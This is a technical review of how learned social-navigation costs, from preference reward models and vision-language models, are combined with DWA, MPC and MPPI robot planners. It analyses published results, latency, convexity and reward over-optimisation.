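The difficulty is that the model must score every candidate before the planner issues its next command, which at five commands a second leaves 200 milliseconds for all the computation. HALO saves time by running its image encoder only once per image. Going by the layer sizes that Seneviratne and colleagues give, the small network that processes each candidate's path mask needs about 0.2 million multiplications, so 25 candidates need about 5 million, compared with several billion for the encoder.

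Seneviratne and colleagues give no timing for the planner itself, but they report that driving networks with the same encoder ran at about 50 Hz (20 milliseconds per decision) on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics processor. This suggests that the reward model would fit comfortably into a DWA cycle.

### HALO's planner

The version of DWA that Seneviratne and colleagues drove on a real robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Husky, samples 25 velocity pairs, simulates each for 1 second and issues five commands a second. It executes the pair a with the lowest value of

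J(a) = J_DWA(a) − λ · R(image, a),  with λ = 1/5

R is the learned reward. J_DWA, the hand-engineered part, consists of the distance from the end of the simulated path to the goal (weight 1/5), the heading error there (weight 1) and the change from the previous command (weight 1).

These weights determine how strongly the reward must favour a motion before the robot chooses it. Suppose the robot is driving straight at 0.6 m/s towards a goal 5 m ahead, and the costs use metres, seconds and radians. Three of its candidates then compare as follows:

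| Candidate | Goal distance | Heading | Change of command | J_DWA | Extra reward needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 0.6 m/s | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | – |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Turn left at 0.4 rad/s | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 4.0 |

The last column is the difference in J_DWA divided by λ. A modest preference for slowing down is enough to slow the robot. To make it swerve, the reward for the turn has to be 4 points higher than the reward for driving straight, which in the Plackett–Luce model means that people would choose the turn 98% of the time. The turn needs such a large difference because the planner penalizes it twice, as a heading error and as a change of command. The reward differences were evidently large enough on the real robot, since it steered around pedestrians.

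J_DWA contains no obstacle cost. The hand-engineered reward used elsewhere in the paper has one, a penalty that rises steeply near anything detected by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In the planner, the learned reward replaces this penalty. The results table marks every method that used LiDAR, and HALO with DWA is not marked. The planner presumably had no measured distances for DWA's braking test either, so the learned reward alone would have had to keep the robot away from walls and people.

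The experiment therefore tested a planner that navigates by camera and relies on the learned reward to avoid obstacles. The phrase "HALO cost term in DWA" might instead suggest a conventional planner with a learned preference cost added.

### What happened in the three scenes

The team compared this planner with ordinary LiDAR-based DWA in three places: an outdoor crossing with pedestrians, a paved area with pedestrians in low light, and an indoor hallway with glass walls. They ran each method ten times in each place and counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

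| Scene | Planner | Success | Path length relative to human driver | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | LiDAR DWA | 80% | 1.04 | 1.68 m |
| Crossing | HALO + DWA | 70% | 1.21 | 0.89 m |
| Low light | LiDAR DWA | 100% | 1.16 | 0.68 m |
| Low light | HALO + DWA | 70% | 1.31 | 1.57 m |
| Glass hallway | LiDAR DWA | 0% | 0.21 | 6.78 m |
| Glass hallway | HALO + DWA | 40% | 0.69 | 4.18 m |

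The Fréchet distance compares the robot's path with the one a human driver took. Imagine one point moving along each path from start to finish, with their speeds chosen to keep the largest gap between them as small as possible. The Fréchet distance is the size of that largest gap. The averages include failed runs, which explains the path lengths below 1 in the hallway.

Over the three scenes, each planner succeeded in 18 of 30 runs. The differences within the scenes are also weaker evidence than the percentages make them seem. If the two planners were equally reliable, a gap as large as the one in low light (ten successes against seven) would still occur about one time in five, and a gap as large as the one in the hallway would occur about one time in eleven.

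The path results are also mixed. At the crossing, HALO with DWA stayed much closer to the human's route than plain DWA, because it used the crosswalk while plain DWA headed directly for the goal. In low light, HALO with DWA strayed more than twice as far from the human's route as plain DWA. Seneviratne and colleagues attribute this to the large distance it kept from pedestrians, which they regard as socially aware. That may be right, but the person who drove the reference path left pedestrians less room.

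In the hallway, plain DWA hit the glass walls and covered only about a fifth of the route on average. LiDAR often fails to detect glass because the beam passes through it. A camera can pick up frames and reflections, and the planner with the learned reward completed the route four times out of ten.

The experiment doesn't show whether learned preferences make DWA better at handling glass, because one planner has a LiDAR and a hand-written obstacle cost, while the other has a camera and a learned reward. Any camera-based obstacle detector that recognised glass might have done as well in the hallway without using human preferences. The three failures in low light could also come from either the reward model or the loss of the LiDAR.

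Separating these effects would require testing a planner with both the LiDAR obstacle cost and the learned reward. The team did not test one, so how it would perform is unknown. This is the obvious combination to try, since LiDAR did well in the two scenes without glass and the camera helped in the scene with glass. It is also the version closest to the additive formula.

One comparison in the paper holds the sensor constant. The team also used the HALO reward to train a network that drives the robot directly, using only the camera. They trained it by implicit Q-learning, which uses recorded data to estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to. The network succeeded in 80%, 90% and 80% of the runs, at least as often as HALO with DWA in every scene and twice as often in the hallway. This may be because the planner uses only the reward for a single action over 1 second, while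 the network was trained to account for later rewards. Another possible reason is that the weight of 1/5 was a poor choice, and the team reports no runs with other values.

The paper's abstract claims a success rate at least 33.3% higher, paths 12.9% shorter and a Fréchet distance 26.6% lower than earlier vision-based methods, and these figures need some care for the same reason. All three match the results at the crossing against VANP, a camera-based driving network, but the success and path length figures come from the trained network, and only the Fréchet figure comes from HALO with DWA.

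### Keeping the obstacle cost

A planner that kept its obstacle cost and put a social term beside it had appeared a year earlier. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, obtained the term from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Nobody collected comparisons of robot behaviour for this purpose, so it is not a preference reward model in the strict sense. The planner's cost is

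C = α · C_goal + β · C_obst + γ · C_social

where α, β and γ are weights. As the robot drives, a fast object detector looks for people, gestures and doors. If it finds none, C_social is zero and the planner is ordinary DWA. If it finds one, the system sends GPT-4V the camera image, the robot's present heading and speed, and some rules of etiquette, such as keeping to the right when passing a person. GPT-4V has to answer with a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop).

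A short program converts the answer into a recommended forward speed v_h and turning rate ω_h. The social cost of a candidate is its distance from this recommendation:

C_social = w_l · |v − v_h| + w_a · |ω − ω_h|

Suppose the robot is driving straight at 0.28 m/s and the vision-language model's answer is to move right and slow down. If the program translates this into a speed reduction of 0.1 m/s and a right turn of 0.4 rad/s (invented values), the recommendation is 0.18 m/s and −0.4 rad/s. With both weights at 1, continuing straight at 0.28 m/s has a cost of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A gentler right turn at 0.18 m/s and −0.2 rad/s has a cost of 0.2, and a left turn of 0.4 rad/s at the original speed has a cost of 0.9. If a wall blocks the right-hand side, the obstacle cost can outweigh the learned cost, and the robot goes elsewhere. Song and colleagues chose a cost term over a direct command because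 vision-language models still make mistakes.

One answer is enough to score every candidate, since only the distance from the recommendation differs between them. The paper's printed algorithm places the query inside the loop over candidates. Followed literally, it would make 25 queries for 25 candidates and take about a minute, so anyone rebuilding the system should move the query outside the loop.

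The team tested the planner on a Turtlebot 2, a small indoor robot, in four scenes where it encountered one person. In each scene, seven participants met each method three times, giving 21 runs per method. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs. User scores are averages on a five-point scale.

| Scene | Successes, DWA | Successes, with social cost | Collisions, DWA | Collisions, with social cost | User score, DWA | User score, with social cost |
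|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 21 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on, person signals stop | 0 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Intersection | 19 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 21 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |
| All four | 61 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 22 of 84 | 6 of 84 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The abstract highlights a 27.4-percentage-point rise in the mean success rate, from 72.6% to 100%. The gesture scene accounts for 21 of the 23 additional successes. In that scene, success meant reacting to a person's signal to stop. Plain DWA receives only LiDAR distances and cannot recognise a signal, so it was bound to score zero. In the other scenes, plain DWA reached the goal in 61 of 63 runs, which left almost no room for improvement.

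The collision figures are more informative. Collisions fell from 26.2% of runs to 7.1%, with a drop in every scene. These figures include runs in which an experimenter stepped in to prevent an imminent collision. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only seven people took part in each scene. Most of plain DWA's collisions happened when it got in a person's way, for instance by cutting in front of them at the intersection, as one would expect from a planner that treats people as stationary obstacles.

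Success and collision are separate measures here, so a run could count as both. Plain DWA succeeded in all 21 doorway runs but had a collision or an intervention in eight of them. Seneviratne and colleagues count a run with a collision as a failure, so the success rates in the two papers are not comparable.

Participants also rated the version with the social cost higher in every scene, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The gap was again largest in the gesture scene, where the questionnaire asked whether the robot had followed the participant's command. At the doorway, plain DWA often failed to find a plan and froze, which participants may have taken for politeness. Song and colleagues note that the freeze looked much like their own method's deliberate stop.

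Both planners kept the obstacle cost, so this comparison is cleaner than HALO's. But the version with the social cost also gained a camera, a person detector and a written list of etiquette rules. A simple program that slowed the robot and kept it to the right whenever the detector found a person might have prevented many of the same collisions. Song and colleagues did not test such a program, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from GPT-4V.

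They also trained a network to copy the human drives in SCAND and tested it without a planner. It reached the goal in 29% of runs and collided in 44%, both far worse than plain DWA.

### How far the robot drives while it waits

GPT-4V took 2 to 3 seconds to answer on average, even after the team had shortened the prompt and restricted the possible answers. At 0.28 m/s, the speed in the paper's example prompt, the robot covers 0.6 to 0.8 m in that time. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 to 4.2 m. If the two are heading towards each other, the gap shrinks by 3.4 to 5 m before the answer arrives.

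A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 2 to 3 m before it received an answer. At five commands a second, the planner also makes 10 to 15 decisions during the wait, each based on an earlier recommendation or none. The obstacle cost still uses fresh LiDAR data, so the robot can respond to obstacles sooner than it can adjust its social behavior. Song and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for the encounters they tested but acknowledge that it could cause problems in busier places.

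### Where this design stands in 2026

*Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, a June 2026 survey by Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, places VLM-Social-Nav among the methods that use a vision-language model as an evaluator and leave the action to the planner. The survey's general formula for such systems has the same structure. It adds weighted costs for the goal, obstacles, social behaviour and deviation from the model's suggestion, and keeps collision avoidance and minimum distances to people as hard constraints outside the sum. Cai and colleagues conclude from a review of published work that layered designs of this kind are currently among the most practical, but they ran no comparison of their own.

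Vision-language models are still too slow to give a new answer in every planning cycle. According to the survey, local planners commonly need to replan about ten times a second or faster, while the models take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to answer. The usual solution is to run the two separately, with the planner using the model's latest answer until a new one arrives. At ten cycles a second and 3 seconds per answer, the planner uses each answer about 30 times.

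A smaller model can reduce the delay. *SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) presents a compact model for robots with limited computing power and evaluates it on a dataset of annotated social scenes. MAction-SocialNav, another compact model in the survey, produces about 1.5 answers a second. A robot driving at 0.28 m/s would travel less than 0.2 m between answers, but the rate is still well short of ten per second.

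*ViLAM* (Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by querying the large model in advance. For about 10,000 images from SCAND, the large model estimated how likely the left, centre and right of the view were to become crowded. A much smaller network learned from these estimates to highlight the relevant parts of an image, and a DWA planner uses the resulting map as a cost. Elnoor and colleagues report success rates 14.2% to 50% higher than those of existing methods. Like HALO, ViLAM does its slow computation during training, so the robot can't query the large model when it meets something unfamiliar while driving.

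Other designs leave the delay in place and change what the slow model supplies. In *LISN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model runs about every 10 seconds and adjusts the costmap and the weights of a fast planner. If the instruction is to follow a doctor, for example, the model raises the weight on people to 2.0 and lowers the weight on the goal to 0.5. The system averaged 91.3% success over five simulated tasks. Such weights stay useful longer than a recommended turn because they depend on the task, not on the robot's position.

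In *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model scores each relevant person or object around the robot from 1 (least important) to 5 (safety-critical), or −1 for a pedestrian worth following. The score sets the height of a bump in the costmap, centred on the person or object's tracked position. The bump follows a moving person because the tracking runs independently of the slow model, whereas an instruction such as "move right and slow down" becomes outdated as the robot moves. The LiDAR obstacle cost remains a separate term. Anything new gets a score of 3 until the model has scored it, and a fast LiDAR check adds a high penalty if something unrecognised appears in the robot's path.

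Liao and colleagues measured the effect of delay by holding back the model's answers on recorded drives from SCAND. With the scores, the planned path was on average 0.55 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.12 m when every object kept the default score of 3. With a delay of 4 seconds, the time the model took to answer on their real robot, 82% of this improvement remained. The sensors and the obstacle cost were the same throughout, so the test isolates the effect of the scores, which HALO's experiments do not. But the robot never drove the planned paths, and the people in a recording can't react to it, so a late answer could not make the next situation worse.

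The team also drove the robot along a crowded 150 m campus corridor, six times with each method. G2-Nav took 278 seconds on average and spent 6.9 of them within 0.3 m of an obstacle. Plain DWA took 392 seconds and spent 11.9 of them that close. A supervisor had to step in twice for DWA and never for G2-Nav. Part of the difference may come from the path planner, since G2-Nav doesn't use DWA to choose its motions. Although DWA dates from the 1990s, it needed far fewer interventions than the four other methods, which needed between 13 and 24 each. Two of those four were learned from data or guided by a vision-language model.

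One of those four was the system from *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It needed 21 interventions in the corridor, although Liao and colleagues ran it with a general-purpose model instead of its usual specially trained one. In their own tests, Fang and colleagues had found it better overall than five competitors, including VLM-Social-Nav. Each team's method did best in that team's own test, so these rankings deserve some caution.

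Fang and colleagues tested VLM-Social-Nav in scenes with several people. They rebuilt it on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, with its original default settings, and ran each scene three times. It did well around a person cleaning a glass wall from a ladder. In a scene with two people walking and talking, it blocked a pedestrian by stopping and rotating in front of them. Near a queue at a vending machine, it kept turning right until it got stuck in front of an obstacle. It failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds in both of these scenes. The default settings came from a different robot, which may have contributed to the failures.

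Their explanation is that VLM-Social-Nav evaluates only the next step. Their own system first generates several complete collision-free paths and draws them on the camera image, and a vision-language model then chooses one. Because the answer arrives late, the robot uses whichever of its current paths is most similar to the chosen one. To check the explanation, the team showed their model only the first 1.2 m of each path. In 33 of 37 snapshots, it chose the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav had. With the full paths in view, their system stayed out of every conversation, photograph and queue in the test. VLM-Social-Nav's problems may therefore come less from the language model's judgement than from having it judge a single short motion, which is also all that a DWA candidate represents.

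## Adding the learned term to model predictive control

MPC evaluates the learned term at every state of a plan that extends several seconds ahead, whereas DWA evaluates it only over a short arc. Gradient-based solvers also need the term to be smooth and, if possible, convex.

### Scoring places the robot has not reached

HALO's reward depends on a camera image. An MPC planner that added this reward to every step of its plan would need images from positions the robot has not yet reached. In their abstract, Seneviratne and colleagues call the planner they tested MPC-based, but it was the version of DWA described in the previous section.

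Projecting the whole planned path onto the current image and scoring it once covers only the part of the path within the camera's field of view. This was a problem even over HALO's short arcs, where the robot sometimes steered around an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the image. A plan that lasts several seconds or goes around a corner leaves the image more often.

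The usual solution is to turn the current sensor data into a map or formula that the planner can evaluate at any position. *Less Is More* (2026) uses a network to convert an elevation map of the ground into a map of how easily the robot can cross it. An MPPI planner then adds up the values of the cells that each simulated path crosses. With a formula, a network sets the coefficients from the sensor data. Another option is to leave out the surroundings and score only positions, speeds and inputs, which the motion model predicts anyway.

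A map or formula of this kind treats the surroundings as fixed at the last sensor reading. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.9 m during the 2.8 seconds that Nav2's MPPI planner looks ahead by default. A gap beside him may score well now, but he may be standing in it when the robot arrives. Replanning reduces this problem, but each plan still relies on positions that will soon be outdated.

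### What a gradient-based solver needs

The gradient measures how the cost changes when each input changes slightly. The solver starts from a guess, often the previous plan, and uses the gradient to adjust each input in the direction that lowers the cost. Suppose a learned term is 1 within a metre of a person and 0 everywhere else. A path that passes the person at 0.6 m costs the same as one at 0.7 m, so the gradient is zero and gives the solver no direction in which to move the path. If the cost falls gradually with distance, the solver can lower it by moving the path away from the person.

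Convexity is a stronger requirement. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no separate valleys, so a solver that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value. *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations* (2026), a paper on energy use in buildings, states that using ordinary neural networks to predict a system's behaviour in MPC can make the problem non-convex. The problem is then harder to solve reliably in real time, and the solution is no longer guaranteed to be the best one. A neural network in the cost can have the same effect.

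Some networks are convex by design. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives the conditions for a simple one. The weights between hidden layers must be non-negative, and the activation functions must be convex and non-decreasing. Weights that run directly from the input to a later layer can have either sign. If the network predicts the next state and takes that prediction as input at the following step, the conditions are stricter and the network can represent less.

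For social costs, convexity is a serious restriction. Suppose a person stands in the middle of a corridor and y is the robot's sideways distance from them in metres, positive to the left. A natural penalty is 1 at y = 0 and falls steadily to 0 at a metre on either side. With the common activation function max(0, ·), a network can produce this penalty as

max(0, y + 1) − 2 · max(0, y) + max(0, y − 1)

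The −2 is a negative weight, which an input-convex network doesn't allow. No other convex function can express "either side, but not through the middle", though it can favour one side. If passing a metre to the left and passing a metre to the right both cost 0, a convex cost can't exceed 0 at the position halfway between them, where the person is standing.

A convex cost doesn't make the whole planning problem convex for a robot that steers. Suppose the robot drives 1 m in a direction θ, and its goal is 1 m straight ahead. The squared distance to the goal is a convex function of the robot's final position. As a function of the direction, it equals 2 − 2 cos θ, which curves downwards beyond 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the robot ends up as far from the goal as it can get, yet the gradient is zero. *Gauss-Newton accelerated MPPI Control* (2025) describes a convex cost applied to the output of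 a complicated motion model as typical of nonlinear MPC. For a wheeled robot, a convex learned term therefore removes one source of poor local minima, but not all of them.

### A quadratic that changes with the surroundings

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation*, kept the learned term convex by making it quadratic. Their controller, Performer-MPC, is an early example of the additive formula in MPC. At each predicted step, the cost is

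hand-engineered cost(z) + ‖P z‖² + qᵀ z

where z contains the robot's position, heading, forward speed and turning rate. The squared length ‖P z‖² never curves downwards, so the learned part is convex for any values of the matrix P and the vector q.

A network computes P and q from an occupancy grid, a map that marks each 5 cm cell around the robot as free or occupied. The network is a Performer, a Transformer variant whose computing time grows linearly with the number of image patches instead of quadratically. It processes the grid once, and the planner uses the resulting formula for all 20 steps of the plan, so it needs no future sensor readings.

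Suppose the robot is approaching a blind corner on its right, and the cost depends only on its sideways position y, measured in metres to the left of the direct line. The hand-engineered cost, y², keeps the robot on that line. If the network outputs the learned term y² − y, the sum is 2y² − y, which is lowest at y = 0.25, so the robot moves 25 cm to the left. For a corner on the left, the network could output y² + y and move the robot to the right. Each quadratic has only one minimum, but the network can put it in a different place for each scene, which partly makes up for the restriction to convex costs. In a few test runs, Performer-MPC passed a person on the left because the right was too narrow, although all the demonstrations had passed on the right.

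The quadratic form also saves computing time. The solver, iterative LQR, repeatedly approximates the cost as quadratic and the robot's dynamics as linear, then solves this simpler problem exactly. Because the learned term is already quadratic, the solver never has to approximate the network. In the speed tests, one iteration took 8.3 milliseconds with the network that ran on the robot, and a plan needed about ten iterations.

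Performer-MPC learned from demonstrations, not preferences. During training, the MPC solver plans with the current network, and the training program compares the plan with the expert's trajectory and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the expert kept 0.4 m to the left at the corner in the example, training could change the learned term to y² − 1.6y, which moves the lowest point of the sum to 0.4. The term learns to correct the hand-engineered cost wherever that cost alone would produce a plan different from the expert's trajectory. One could train the same quadratic on preferences, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

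The hand-engineered part of the cost penalises high speeds, sharp turns, distance from the goal, heading error and coming too close to obstacles. The planner accounts for obstacles only through this soft cost, so a large learned term could in principle outweigh it. However, a second MPC, which uses only the hand-engineered cost, then drives the robot towards an intermediate point of the resulting plan. The learned term helps choose that point but isn't used to compute the final command. Xiao and colleagues report that this worked better than executing the first input of the original plan.

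### How Performer-MPC performed

The team compared Performer-MPC with the same MPC without the learned term and with an explicit policy. The explicit policy used the same type of network to output the intermediate point directly, without solving the first MPC problem.

In a simulated test, the robot had to pass through a doorway to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. Regular MPC succeeded in 24 of 100 runs. In most of the other runs, it drove to the point on the wall nearest the goal and got stuck there, since every way out would first have increased its distance from the goal. Performer-MPC succeeded in 86 runs after training on 2,000 demonstrations from a slow offline planner. An ordinary global planner would also have found the door, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, but the test shows that a quadratic term can lead the robot away from its goal when it needs to make a detour.

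In ten runs per controller on a real robot, Performer-MPC completed a cluttered obstacle course more often than the two alternatives. The team then ran each controller ten times in each of two social situations: a blind corner with a pedestrian approaching from the other side, and a person standing in the robot's way. A pedestrian and an observer rated each run on a five-point scale.

| Situation | Regular MPC | Explicit policy | Performer-MPC |
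|---|---|---|---|
| Blind corner, same place as the demonstrations | 1.88 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
| Blind corner, new place | 2.38 | 3.17 | 3.87 |
| Person in the way, same place | 1.55 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Person in the way, new place | 1.96 | 4.08 | 4.10 |

Regular MPC cut the corner closely and usually got stuck in front of the person blocking its way. The explicit policy did slightly better than Performer-MPC at the familiar corner, but its score fell by one point at the new one, where it also failed 20% of the time. Performer-MPC scored almost the same at both corners, probably because the planner still accounts for walls and distances when the network's output is poor.

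The nine raters were all members of the research team. They didn't know which controller they were rating, but not every rater tried every condition, and Xiao and colleagues recommend treating the scores as pilot findings. The people who drove the robot in the demonstrations followed the same criteria that the questionnaire asked about. The scores therefore measure how well the robot reproduced one team's idea of polite behavior.

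About 30 demonstrations were enough for each social situation, but each situation had its own network, and it's unclear whether one network could handle several situations. The occupancy grid also doesn't distinguish people from furniture. In tests with a person in the way, the learned controllers at first tended to memorise the building's layout and sometimes ignored the person. The team fixed this by randomly adding and removing obstacles in the training data.

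### A learned layer in the costmap

A single quadratic valley can't describe the space around a queue, where the robot may enter at the back but not from the side. A map can. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, trained a network to draw "social obstacles" on a costmap. Their route planner, a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, charges the following cost for moving to a neighbouring cell:

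distance + cost from the building map + cost from current sensor data + learned social cost

The network takes in a 24 × 24 m grid showing where people are standing and where the goal is, and outputs a grid of the same size. It draws a U-shaped wall around a queue, open at the back, and fills the gap between people who are talking. Suppose the robot's goal is a counter 6 m away, and the route through the end of the queue is 14 m long. Without the social layer, the robot takes the direct route and cuts the line. If crossing the wall adds a cost of 100, the direct route costs 106, so the robot joins the queue.

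A program generates the training data, which contain no preferences or demonstrations. It draws the social obstacles first and then places people to match, which is much easier than finding the obstacles for a given arrangement of people. The team generated 500,000 examples, with queues of two to five people and one pair of people talking, and then tested whether the costs on new maps led to acceptable paths.

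| Test maps | Number | People | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue only | 400 | 2 to 15 in the queue | 95.75% |
| Groups only | 300 | 1 to 5 groups of 2 to 7 | 98.67% |
| Queue and groups | 300 | 2 to 9 in the queue, 1 to 3 groups of 2 to 4 | 97.33% |

The network handled longer queues and more groups than it had trained on, but the test maps were also synthetic, with the same straight queues and spacing between people as the training maps. It often failed when someone stood more than a metre out of line, and it began to miss queues with gaps of about 3 m. It could also mistake a group near the goal for a queue. Eirale and colleagues also ran the system on a real TIAGo robot. The robot joined queues from several directions and drove around groups, but they give no success rate for these runs.

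In this system the learned cost shapes the route, and an MPPI planner follows that route. This division suits queues because, at Nav2's default settings, MPPI plans only 1.4 m ahead, which is too short to find the end of a long line. The same layer could also influence MPPI directly if its costs were in the map MPPI uses, because Nav2 has a critic that reads the costmap along each rollout.

A map can also keep information about people who are no longer in view. Once the robot has joined the queue, the last person hides the others. The system leaves a marker where it last detected each person and removes it only when that area is in view and the laser finds nothing there. A similar memory might have helped HALO with obstacles that left the image. The markers work here because people in a queue mostly stand still, but a marker for someone walking past would soon be in the wrong place.

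### What changes with sampling

MPPI does not need gradients or a convex cost function. This makes it easy to add a critic that penalizes driving through a person in the corridor, a penalty that no convex function can express.

Smooth costs still help. In the conference talk *On Use of Nav2 MPPI Controller*, Macenski calls it "critical" to inflate the costmap smoothly, so that costs fall gradually with distance from an obstacle. This is probably because a cost with a sharp edge is the same for a rollout that clears an obstacle by a centimetre as for one that clears it by a metre. The average of such rollouts may pass very close to the obstacle.

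This freedom requires many more evaluations. Performer-MPC's solver plans 20 steps ahead and needs about ten iterations, so it predicts roughly 200 states per plan, not counting some extra checks on how far to move at each iteration. MPPI simulates 56,000 states per plan at Nav2's default settings, and 112,000 with Nav2's other suggested combination of 2,000 rollouts at 30 cycles a second.

This affects which learned terms are practical. HALO's small scoring network needs about 0.2 million multiplications per candidate, so scoring 1,000 rollouts once each would take 200 million per cycle, which a graphics processor can handle easily. Scoring all 56,000 states separately would take 11 billion per cycle, or 560 billion a second at 50 cycles a second, which is far too much for the ordinary processors on which Nav2's planner usually runs. A quadratic like Performer-MPC's, with a 5 × 5 matrix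 P, needs about 35 multiplications per state, or 2 million per cycle. A costmap needs only one lookup per state, and by default Nav2's critic checks only every second point of a rollout. It is therefore usually best to run a large network once per cycle and have it produce a map or a few coefficients that the planner can evaluate quickly.

### A learned function as the whole objective

Krupa and colleagues replaced the hand-engineered cost with σ, their learned trajectory cost, and used it as the whole MPC objective. They allow σ to be any function that standard tools can train, including networks that aren't differentiable everywhere, though such a choice doesn't guarantee stability. For systems with linear dynamics, σ can be a quadratic or an input-convex network, so that the learned objective doesn't make the problem non-convex.

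In the tests, the controller had to bring the three simulated masses to rest. The preferences came from formulas, not people, so the tests did not measure how well the method handles human inconsistency. The formulas did let the researchers measure exactly how far each learned controller fell short of the ideal.

In the first study, a hidden quadratic cost decided the preferences. The team ran each learned controller from 200 random starting states and compared its average hidden cost with that of an MPC that used the hidden cost itself.

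| Training comparisons | Correct predictions on new pairs | Average cost (ideal controller = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the cost was only 1.3% above the ideal. Control generally improved with more comparisons, but the function trained on 100 comparisons controlled the masses worse than the one trained on 60, even though it predicted preferences slightly better.

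The mismatch is larger in the second study, which rewarded fast settling. A trajectory has settled once the masses stay close to their resting positions. The formula broke ties in favor of the trajectory with the lower peak input, which is the largest force applied to a mass. The researchers also trained controllers without this tie-breaker. In both versions, they removed the first study's input limit of 1 so that the controllers could settle the masses faster.

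| Training comparisons | Correct predictions | Median settling time, with tie-breaker | Average peak input, with tie-breaker | Median settling time, without | Average peak input, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 steps | 0.52 | 10 steps | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 steps | 0.51 | 10 steps | 1.53 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 steps | 3.21 | 7 steps | 3.06 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 steps | 2.38 | 5 steps | 5.48 |
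| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 steps | 2.38 | 5 steps | 6.38 |

The comparisons rewarded settling quickly. After 20 comparisons, the learned function predicted preferences better than random weights did (90.6% against 83.2%), but the masses took 16 steps to settle instead of 10, and more than 30 in the slowest run.

The last column shows what happens to a quantity that the preferences leave out. Without the tie-breaker, no comparison favored gentle control. The controller settled the masses faster, as preferred, but its average peak input rose to 6.38, more than six times the limit in the first study. Something similar could happen if people compared videos of a robot and preferred the one that arrived sooner, without noticing how hard its motors were working. A hard limit on the inputs prevents this regardless of the preferences, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues restored one, set at 2, in the follow-up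 study.

### Why accurate predictions can give poor control

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the pairs with different starting states, which made many comparisons easy to predict. Krupa and colleagues also trained 20 functions for each number of comparisons and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test pairs. Selecting on the test pairs makes the reported accuracy slightly too high, and accuracy on those pairs is only loosely related to how well the controllers work.

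A more general problem is that the test pairs come from recorded runs, but MPC searches all permitted trajectories for the one with the lowest score. A function can rank the recorded trajectories almost perfectly and still incorrectly score the one the solver finds.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied this problem with MPPI and reward models trained on preferences. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to open a drawer. A network trained to copy demonstrations opened the drawer in all ten runs without the planner. The planner added noise to this network's plan and used the reward model to score the variations. The planner had access to the exact simulator, so errors in predicting the arm's motion could not explain a failure.

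One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of short clips without knowing their true scores. A reward model trained on these comparisons was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons, the best of any model in the study. But when MPPI strongly favoured the plans that the reward model scored highest, the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. In one recorded run, it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

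The person had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs, and further tests suggest that the planner needed the information in these pairs. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs by their true scores, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. Leaving out 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they left out the 55 pairs that the person couldn't decide, the drawer never opened, even though all the remaining labels were correct. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible. A planner mostly compares slight variations on one plan, so the model has to rank nearly equal options correctly. Easy comparisons raise the model's measured accuracy without training it to do this.

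The researchers also measured how well the models ranked the planner's own candidates. One drawer model predicted 88% of new comparisons correctly, but its scores for the candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true values, which is close to random. For a simulated hopping robot, the scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward at individual steps in the training data, but 0.66 across the planner's candidates. A standard accuracy test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model will work in the planner. A more useful test would use people's comparisons of candidates that the planner generated while the robot was driving.

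It is hard to judge which of two candidate trajectories from the planner is better. Bakshi and Bose each judged 100 such pairs and called about 70% of them ties. Preferences may therefore work better for choosing between clearly different manoeuvres, such as waiting at a door or going first, than for fine-tuning a path, but nobody has yet tested this on a mobile robot.

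## Scale and weight of the learned term

A reward model can rank every candidate trajectory correctly and still lead the planner to choose the wrong one, because the planner adds the model's scores to other costs. This problem doesn't arise when the learned function is the whole objective. Krupa and colleagues had their MPC solver minimise the learned function σ alone, so only the order of the trajectories mattered. Doubling σ or adding 100 to it would not have changed which trajectory had the lowest value.

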